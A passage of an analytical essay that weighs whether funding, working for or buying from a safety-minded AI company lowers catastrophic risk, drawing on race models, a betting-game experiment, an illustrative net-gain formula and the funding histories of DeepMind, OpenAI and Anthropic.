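Some people who worry about AI have founded another company in response. In Gan's model, a race between two companies takes about 28 months and carries a 53% risk. Three companies take 18 months with a 75% risk, and four take less than 15 months with an 81% risk. As the number of companies grows, each one wants a bigger reduction in hazard before it will accept a delay, because it has more rivals to beat and takes into account a smaller share of the danger. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds its own hazard, the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested, though individual companies may slow down.

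Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, competing companies share a fixed pool of resources, and each splits its part between speed and safety. When more companies share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely.

They also find that companies expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level) only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, companies race even though they expect success to be worth less than nothing. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda said that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

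The effect of extra resources also changes at the critical number of companies. If every company gets more, AI always arrives sooner. Below the critical number, a catastrophe also becomes less likely because the companies put enough into safety, but above it a catastrophe becomes more likely. This result doesn't directly apply to a gift to one company, which would also change who leads, but it suggests that extra investment is less dangerous in a race between two or three companies than in a crowded one.

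Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about one company's restraint. In their model, competitors should slow down if a company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously. UChicago Harris also reports that a public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect. A backer would therefore want a company to make a promise that its rivals can check and that it can't easily withdraw.

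Gan also considers removing leads altogether, which is the opposite of helping one company gain a large lead. If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign competitors would also learn from what was published.

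### Do people cut corners when they fall behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player played a company and repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved the player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

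Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever had taken more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

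Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held.

The findings about competition come from exploratory analysis done afterwards. The clearest is that players tended to choose Unsafe right after their opponent did. In the fullest statistical model, a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position had about 83% higher odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

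The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 34% higher for each step they were behind (coefficient −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048). This result was not statistically significant without an adjustment for the player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show those further ahead as slightly more likely to choose it again. Simpler models that ignored these combinations of previous choices showed no tendency for players who were behind to take more risks.

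The setback in this game hurt only the winner who had taken the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han built on an earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which the risk also falls only on the unsafe player. Because an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, the experiment can't show how people behave when they might ruin their opponent as well. Every pair also competed under the same rules, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of competition itself. It gives some support to the idea that one company's recklessness encourages another's, but very little to a specific claim about companies in second place.

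### If the companies have different values

Armstrong and colleagues give every company the same enmity, Fudenberg and Koh give both companies the same profit function, and the companies in Gan's model are identical until one holds back. We can use these models to estimate the effect of a lead or of one company's restraint, but not how much better the world would be if more responsible people won.

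Armstrong and colleagues mention letting enmity vary between companies as a possible refinement of their model, and this is easy to do. The leader's safety then depends on the runner-up's enmity, because the runner-up decides whether to mount a challenge. In the first example, the companies had capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2. If the careful company is in second place and has an enmity of only 0.4, it is fairly content to let a safe rival win, so the leader can be completely safe. If backers then raise the careful company's capability to 2.0, it leads by 0.4, but the company now in second place has an enmity of 0.8. The careful company's safety can therefore be only 0.5, and the risk rises from zero to 50%.

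This depends on the model's assumption that every company fears a disaster equally, so that any leader is as safe as its lead allows. Most backers would reject that assumption. A careless real company might doubt the danger and fail to use even a large lead to be safer, in which case replacing it as leader could reduce the risk considerably. But that company would also compete harder from second place, so its careful rival would need a large lead to be safe.

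Fudenberg and Koh say that companies would pace more readily if they cared about the harm to society as well as their own profits. They don't work out what happens if only one of the two cares. A leader that cared could pause, but an indifferent rival could then catch up and push ahead, so the benefit might last only as long as the lead.

The models also omit the main thing a careful company hopes to do with its lead, which is to put thousands of AI researchers to work on alignment for several months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the safety threshold rises at the same rate whoever is ahead, and in Gan's main case every company spends the same share on safety research. Including this use of a lead would strengthen the case for backing a careful company. The models also leave out the possibility that money for one company draws more investors into the whole industry, which would weaken the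 case.

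## How much can one supporter change?

A backer has to weigh the benefit of a better leader against the harm of a faster race. The sum below does this roughly. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published estimate, and it has four quantities:

- **p** is how much the support raises the favoured company's chance of leading at the critical time.
- **d** is how much less likely a catastrophe is if the better company leads.
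- **q** is the probability that the supporter has picked the better company.
- **s** is how much risk the support adds by speeding up the whole field.

If the supporter has picked the better company, the risk falls by p × d. If not, it rises by the same amount. Weighting these outcomes by their probabilities, q and 1 − q, and subtracting the cost of speed gives:

**net gain = p × d × (2q − 1) − s**

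Suppose that p is 1 percentage point, d is 10 points and q is 0.7. The gain is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.4, or 0.04 percentage points, before subtracting s. If q is 0.5, the gain is zero however large p and d are, and only the harm from speed, s, remains. Even if the supporter is certain to be right, the gain is only 0.1 percentage points.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how small s has to be. A race that takes 69 months instead of 18 carries 69 points less risk, or about 1.4 points less for each month of delay. At that rate, the 0.04-point gain disappears if the support speeds up the whole field by one day. Gan assumed a high starting risk, and a lower one would allow a few more days.

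A small supporter has only a tiny effect on both the race and who leads it. Whether the support does good or harm depends on the ratio between these two effects, so even small supporters can't ignore s.

It is also easy to overestimate d, which includes only the difference in risk that depends on what the leader does while it is ahead. Suppose someone thinks AI carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if one company builds it and 30% if another does. The second company will probably build it anyway, some months later, so d is less than the full 15 points.

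### Donors and customers

Donors now have to compare themselves with very large investors. Particle News reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026, at a valuation of about $965 billion. OpenAI had valued itself at $852 billion that March, according to WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. Amazon alone committed up to $25 billion to Anthropic in April, on top of an earlier $8 billion. InterCapital notes that Anthropic promised in return to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

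A $1 million gift is 1/65,000 of that round. Even if the whole round raised Anthropic's chance of leading by 10 points, the donor's proportional share would be about 0.00015 points. With d and q as before, this reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one in 16 million, before subtracting s. Buying shares may do even less, because Anthropic is now public and people who buy its stock on the market usually pay another investor. Donors can change much more when a company is young and short of money, but they also have the least evidence then of how its leaders will behave.

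A customer who pays Anthropic $240 a year supplies about one part in 340 million of its annualised sales of $81 billion. Large corporate customers matter far more, and their choices last. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has 54% of the corporate market for AI coding. PitchBook's analysts expect a lead on benchmarks to lose half its value in six to twelve months, but they expect switching to stay difficult because customers have built the tool into the systems they use to test and release software. This is a judgment written for investors, not a measurement of how many customers leave. If it is right, a corporate buyer's support can last for years, but it will also be hard to withdraw if the company behaves badly.

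Customers who switch from one AI company to another have an advantage over donors, because they move money within the industry, while a donor or a new customer adds to the total. Similarly, a researcher who moves between rivals, as Jan Leike did, adds no new labour to the field. For a given p, s should therefore be lower for people who switch than for people who bring in new money or labour.

### Government contracts

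In 2026 the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* says this label is typically reserved for foreign adversaries. The company kept growing. Particle News puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at roughly $14 billion in February and $47 billion when it filed to sell shares a few months later. Its valuation overtook OpenAI's over the same period.

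This suggests that losing one government's business doesn't decide which company leads when private demand is so strong. The loss may still have affected Anthropic's growth, since nobody knows how fast it would have grown with the contracts. A government also has less need than a private supporter does to back one company, because it can impose the same rule on all of them.

### Would someone else do the job?

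The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated 2024), rejects an argument sometimes made by people who work on making AI more capable, that somebody else would do the same work if they refused. Companies make an offer because they expect the applicant to do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that they are short of talent, so an extra recruit probably increases how much work gets done. And if the work is harmful, there is a common-sense moral case for not doing it oneself.

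The argument also undermines the case for backing a company. A researcher whom the company could fully replace doesn't speed up AI, but doesn't help the company lead either, so p and s are both zero.

An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours tried to estimate how much one person speeds up the field. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the number by 1/6,000. The adviser thought that what a safety-minded person learned in such a job probably outweighed this speedup. If progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers, 1/6,000 of an 18-month race is about two hours. At the rate taken from Gan's model, two hours add about 0.004 points of risk. With d and q as before, the researcher would have to raise the company's chance of leading by 0.1 points to offset that risk.

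That is a demanding target for one engineer among many, though perhaps not for a rare specialist. But a rare specialist also speeds up AI more than the average researcher. 80,000 Hours thinks building larger models on more data probably speeds up AI the most, which would make pretraining one of the most harmful jobs by this measure. The organisation is wary of the adviser's argument because people can use such reasoning to justify unethical work.

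80,000 Hours gives different advice for different roles. Alignment, information security and some policy jobs can reduce risk even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall, a benefit that the sum leaves out. Most other jobs, from model engineering to sales and human resources, mainly make the company more successful and bring powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding these unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good", which in the sum means a q close to 1. It discloses that its largest funder is the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded.

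Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic that might reduce risk directly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he feels worse about a world without Anthropic than about the present one. He adds that the comparison requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since some might be at OpenAI and others at nonprofits or in government. He also thinks a particular job can be worth doing at a company that does more harm than good, although an employee should by default expect to strengthen whatever the company is already doing.

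Others have concluded that they can do more from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, so he does not treat the choice of company as the main problem. In his resignation posts, Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions.

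Employees can also use their position without resigning, and doing so does not depend on raising p. According to 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities obtained clarifications and commitments. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's warning after he resigned.

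### When supporters back different companies

The calculation so far treats each supporter separately. Rob Wiblin raised a problem with this when he interviewed Karnofsky in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had supporters who wanted that company to lead for the sake of safety. They couldn't all succeed, and together they might speed up AI without giving the safest company any advantage.

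Karnofsky called the situation "genuinely really tough" but didn't think disagreement ruined the strategy. He said people's opinions might correlate somewhat with the truth, and that if 60% of them went to one company, 30% to another and 10% to a third, the result would probably still be good. He also suggested that all three might be better than the alternatives. He told listeners not to trust any recommendation from him about which company to join, because he had a conflict of interest.

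We can apply the sum to his example with a small change. Suppose there are 100 supporters, and each raises a chosen company's chance of leading by 0.1 points, taken equally from the other two companies' chances. Suppose also that one company is 10 points safer than the other two, which are equally risky.

| Supporters who back the safest company | Change in its chance of leading | Change in risk, before the cost of speed |
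|---|---|---|
| 100 | +10 points | −1 point |
| 60 | +4 points | −0.4 points |
| 30 | −0.5 points | +0.05 points |
| 10 | −3.5 points | +0.35 points |

Karnofsky is right that disagreement doesn't automatically cancel the benefit. With three companies, and ignoring the harm from speeding up AI, the supporters do some good as long as more than a third of them choose the safest one. But a 60/30/10 split loses three-fifths of the benefit they would have had if they had all chosen correctly, while the harm from speeding up the field stays roughly the same. At the rate from Gan's model, 100 supporters who agreed could bring AI forward by about 22 days in total before the harm outweighed the benefit, compared with nine days under the split.

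His example also assumes that the most popular company is the safest. If the safest company has only 30% of the supporters, all the supporters' combined effort slightly increases the risk, even if it doesn't speed anything up. Wiblin suggested a public scorecard of each company's safety practices, which could help people agree, but would also lead more of them to make the same mistake if it measured the wrong things.

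If all three companies are better than the alternatives, as Karnofsky also suggests, the division would matter much less, because support for any of them would reduce the chance that a worse company leads. This benefit would be greater if worse companies were close to the lead. But in spring 2026 Meta was about four months behind, so most of the competition was among the three.

Supporters have become more divided since then. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. People who would once have joined or praised the company may now oppose it, and their efforts partly cancel out those of its remaining backers.

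### Does one company's progress speed up its rivals?

The largest disagreement about s concerns the favoured company's own work. Karnofsky thinks that AI would slow down only slightly if everyone who shared his fears left the industry. Shaya Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race significantly. Zarkesh joined the company in 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and left in the summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic has advanced the frontier itself, that Chinese developers have progressed faster through distillation (training a model on another model's answers), and that competition from Anthropic has pushed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

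Zarkesh knows Anthropic from the inside and has since spoken to many employees of its rivals, but the letter doesn't estimate how many months of acceleration Anthropic has caused. Release dates don't show this either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after Claude Fable 5.2, so it must have done most of the work before it saw Anthropic's model, though it may still have brought the release forward. Shortening safety tests to do so would have increased the risk directly, whereas doing less work on the product might not have mattered much. An earlier release also doesn't necessarily mean that superintelligence arrives earlier, because a company can continue its research while a finished model waits for release.

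According to 80,000 Hours, one company's progress may speed up others through leaks, published findings and fear of falling behind. But companies also compete for limited computing power, staff and investment, so one company's gains may leave less for the others. 80,000 Hours adds that slower progress now could lead to a faster and more dangerous jump later if the supply of computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

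In Gan's model, going from two companies to three adds 22 points of risk. If the third company has a one-in-three chance of leading, it would have to be 66 points safer than its rivals to offset that. Hardly anyone claims so large a difference. But if rivals would otherwise have taken over much of its staff and investment, as Karnofsky expects, the third company would add less than 22 points.

Zarkesh is even more concerned about cooperation. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by its distrust of competitors, and Zarkesh fears that this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of them. That would make it harder to agree on a common rule. By Gan's figures, such a rule would reduce the risk by 69 points, so making it 0.1 points less likely would add about 0.07 points of risk, more than the 0.04 points that the supporter in the first example hoped to remove. By the same arithmetic,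 there is a case for backing a company that makes a common rule more likely, even if the support has no effect on who leads.

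## What came of earlier attempts?

People who feared advanced AI began backing AI companies in 2010, when a few million dollars could still determine whether one got started. Most wanted influence over how the company behaved, as well as a better company leading the race. It is easier to find out whether they had that influence, and for how long, than whether they made the world safer.

### DeepMind and the promised ethics board

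In 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, and two colleagues wanted to build artificial general intelligence, but few investors were interested. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who warned that AI could destroy humanity, introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel's firm invested £1.4 million, and the founders named their company DeepMind. They believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world from the danger because they understood it.

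Elon Musk invested in DeepMind later, after Hassabis pointed out that hostile machines could follow human colonists to Mars. Musk wanted to be closer to the people building the technology. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested and joined the board. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023), Tallinn said he had invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat, and that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care".

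Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when large companies began bidding for researchers. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $44 million to hire the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, after an auction that DeepMind had quickly dropped out of.

DeepMind's founders would sell only if nobody could use its technology for military purposes and an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversaw any artificial general intelligence. According to Metz and colleagues, Facebook offered more money but refused these conditions, while Google accepted them and offered $650 million. Tallinn told the Oxford Martin School much the same, though he hadn't been part of the negotiations. The founders' fears therefore affected the sale, because they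 accepted less money to get the promises.

DeepMind's investors lost whatever control they had when Google bought all the company's shares in January 2014. Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* reports that the fund held 4.5 million of the 16.4 million shares, or 27%, at the time of the sale. Hassabis held 21%. Thiel and Musk made a profit, but Musk was unhappy about the outcome.

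DeepMind's founders asked for the right kinds of protection, but they had sold the company that was supposed to provide them. The ethics board first met in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The founders later sought a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which quotes a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, says that Hassabis told staff the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote, Google also dropped the promise in its AI principles not to develop AI for weapons.

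### OpenAI as an alternative to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

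Musk had his own reasons to distrust Google. At his birthday party that July he argued with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, who thought digital minds should compete with humans and that the best would win. Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. A few weeks later both men attended the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board.

Musk, Altman and several researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind quoted in *Book review*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed. Musk and Reid Hoffman, another early supporter of OpenAI, had been guests at the ethics board meeting and had heard DeepMind's plans. Hassabis had hoped to reduce the danger by gathering the best AI developers in one team. Musk can't have got the idea for OpenAI from the meeting, because he and Altman had been discussing it since May. Still,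 the board was meant to make DeepMind safer, and its meeting had included two people who soon supported a competitor.

Altman proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide.

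OpenAI was competing with DeepMind before it publicly launched. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to offer even more, because without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Higher salaries attract talented people to the field and make a company more dependent on large investors, though they don't by themselves bring dangerous AI closer.

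### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and received no shares in return. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains the decision. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems.

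OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger arrangement. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped that a leading company's interest would make safety research more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to do it.

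Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave him better information about OpenAI than most funders would have had, but made it harder for him to judge the company independently.

Critics questioned the price of the board seat at the time. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, the company must have been giving up the seat for something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's approval. On this view, Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI an endorsement as well as money in exchange for influence.

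The seat gave Karnofsky a hearing, but it is hard to find a decision that he changed. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a contributor who had reread messages from the period and talked to Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The contributor added that a director's influence is difficult to prove and that there might be legal limits on what anyone could reveal. The litigation emails contain one hint of his influence. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, passed on Altman's report that Karnofsky was "irked" by plans for a for-profit company. Karnofsky had raised the possibility of giving more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, without committing to it, and Altman suggested a figure of $100 million. OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being, but its founders were also fighting over who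 would control the new company, which may explain the delay just as well.

The same contributor thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, since it already existed. They thought it would more likely have needed new money sooner and created its for-profit company earlier. Another participant was less sure, and compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model, $30 million gives a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of success. The same sum raises the chance from 63% to 73% for a laboratory that already has $100 million, and makes almost no difference for one with $1 billion.

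A former board member of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, called this a bad analogy, because Vicarious had raised money with an exciting story and smaller milestones along the way. They had already pointed out that OpenAI could in theory draw on up to $1 billion from its original donors. But the donors' promise was less secure than it sounds. Six months after the grant, Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI, and he left in early 2018, when OpenAI suddenly needed money. The grant may therefore have helped keep OpenAI going at a difficult time, which would make the grant's effects larger, whether good or bad.

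Karnofsky defended the grant in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. He considered the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of its purpose was to take part in early decisions, and on the whole he judged the grant favourably.

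In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities. Karnofsky named none in his answer to Patel. There may have been some, but the public evidence for the grant's main benefit is his favourable opinion and one sympathetic account.

### Who would control OpenAI?

OpenAI's leaders concluded within two years that donations wouldn't be enough. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, its leading researcher, wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially each year, according to emails OpenAI published. He thought the hardware needed to build artificial general intelligence could cost less than $10 billion. By then Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

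They then disagreed about control. Musk wanted more than half the shares and initial control of the company, though he said this would soon be diluted. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote that this would give him a path to absolute power over the technology. They reminded him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he himself feared Hassabis would create one. They thought it would be a mistake to build a company in which Musk could choose to become a dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he wanted so much to be chief executive and whether AI was truly his main motivation.

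Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough. He would give nothing more until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup". According to Metz and colleagues, he later tried to take over OpenAI and combine it with his car company Tesla, and left when the others resisted. OpenAI announced in 2018 that his departure would avoid a future conflict of interest with Tesla, and listed Karnofsky among the remaining directors. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that the struggle led to Altman becoming chief executive.

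The donor who had pledged the most money had lost his influence over OpenAI. In 2019, while Karnofsky was still a director, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In October 2025 it turned this company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profits. The nonprofit kept a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's, and the power to appoint the directors. It still has formal control, but the company has to satisfy investors, which the founders had set out to avoid.

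Musk sued OpenAI over these changes, and The Verge (2026) lists exhibits from the jury trial. OpenAI argued that he had wanted much the same thing. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes an email in which he told OpenAI's leaders that the project "needs billions per year immediately". Both sides can find support in the emails, because Musk objected to a commercial OpenAI mainly when someone else would run it.

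### Anthropic and its first investors

Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thought the agreement with Microsoft was making the company too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, and that they left when this failed. In 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic, planning to build AI under much tighter controls.

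Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard about the new company, and later led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Tallinn was pleased that the company would focus on safety, but told Semafor he also thought, "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development. He asked for a director he trusted instead of a board seat for himself, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of a research institute on AI risk who was then at Open Philanthropy.

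Within about two years Anthropic needed far more money than such investors could provide. Amazon invested $4 billion and Google $2 billion. Altman and Musk had started OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be first. Google was now funding Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over its dependence on Microsoft.

By April 2023 Tallinn believed his strategy had failed. An institute he had co-founded had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, and neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded had signed it. Anthropic said it didn't sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn still considered it much more safety-conscious than its competitors, and said it had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he thought the leading companies were moving so fast that even conscientious ones could no longer keep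 AI under control, and he wanted governments to limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model.

Tallinn backed the developer he trusted most, early enough to influence its board, and concluded that a careful competitor wasn't enough. His disappointment is strong evidence against the strategy because he didn't think he had chosen the wrong company.

### How distrust leads to another company

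Musk signed the pause letter and founded xAI, the forerunner of today's SpaceXAI, in the same year. According to The Decoder, by the time he sued OpenAI, xAI aimed to build the most powerful AI model by the end of 2024. Sutskever, who had taken part in the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023, left OpenAI the following year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The new company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure couldn't distort its work.

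Altman reasoned in 2015 that somebody will build advanced AI and the company in front can't be trusted, so a more trustworthy group should compete with it. The same reasoning can justify any of these companies. The founders often had good grounds for distrust, since Google did end up controlling DeepMind's oversight, and OpenAI did become commercial. But the distrusted company stayed in the race each time, and the new one needed researchers, computing power and investors to compete. By Gan's figures, a third company has to be far safer than the other two to make up for the danger it adds. Sutskever and Brockman's letter to Musk is unusual because they raised the same suspicion about their own side that had led them to oppose Google.

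The scientists who built the atomic bomb also raced because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left in December. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Most of his colleagues stayed even after Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the project, and they tested the first bomb in July. Rotblat later said that some stayed because they were curious to see whether it would work, some because they hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

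The competitors in AI are real, so people who carry on are not simply ignoring good news, as Rotblat's colleagues could. But the usual reason for backing an AI company is less likely to expire, because it applies to whichever rival is ahead. It can also rest on a bad estimate of that rival, as the fear of Germany did. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", after seeing figures that showed Google far ahead in papers submitted to a leading conference. Less than five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google was trying to catch up.

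### What would have happened without the backers?

The backers' main defence is that if worried investors had stayed away, others would probably have funded similar companies run by people who cared less about the danger. Karnofsky makes this comparison when he defends OpenAI. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the backers' support, but large companies wanted advanced AI before OpenAI existed. In 2012, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu all bid for Hinton's three-person team, and the price reached tens of millions of dollars.

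Tallinn has made a similar argument about his investment in Anthropic. He says that well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising money, and that Anthropic could have raised as much from venture capitalists. He thinks its founders preferred investors like him because they didn't want a demand for profits to shape their early strategy. He also spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety, and doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest.

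Defenders can also point to these companies' safety research. In 2017 DeepMind was testing AI systems in simple grid-based games to learn how to switch off a dangerous system and prevent unintended side effects, according to Fortune (2017). That year, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers jointly published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. These companies also gave safety researchers salaries, computing power and advanced models to study, when few universities could offer all three. A backer may reasonably think that without them the same AI would have arrived a little later, with fewer people who knew how to make it safe.

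This defence is stronger for later support than for earlier. Anthropic could probably have found other investors in 2021, and OpenAI was already operating in 2017. But DeepMind was looking for money when hardly anyone was interested in artificial general intelligence, so its first investors may have made the race start sooner.

A replaceable backer, like a replaceable employee, does little harm but can't take much credit for the safety research either. Backers can take more credit if they brought something ordinary investors wouldn't have, such as Tallinn's patience about profits or Karnofsky's presence on the board. Open Philanthropy argued this in 2017, when it said the case for its grant to OpenAI depended on the partnership. This defence relies on the backers' influence, which didn't last in the two older cases. Google bought out DeepMind's investors, Musk left OpenAI within three years,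 and Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board was temporary.

The research is hard to count as a pure gain, because some of it also improved the products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped turn GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT, which was easy enough to use that it attracted 100 million people a week within a year. Metz and colleagues describe how Google then hurried to release its own chatbot, Bard. Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI to stop Google from developing advanced AI first, and this is the clearest case in this history of a company founded as a safer alternative making its rival move faster. Google might still have released a similar product later without that pressure.

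## How has Anthropic used its position?

Anthropic is the main current test of whether backing a careful company works. Jaan Tallinn and other investors worried about AI funded its start, and many researchers joined because they shared that fear. By November 2026 it had reached the position its backers wanted, tied with OpenAI for first place. Outsiders can't see its leaders' motives, but they can ask of each decision whether a company that cared only about winning would have made it too. If so, the decision doesn't prove bad faith, but it gives backers no reason to think they chose well.

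### Anthropic's argument for being at the frontier

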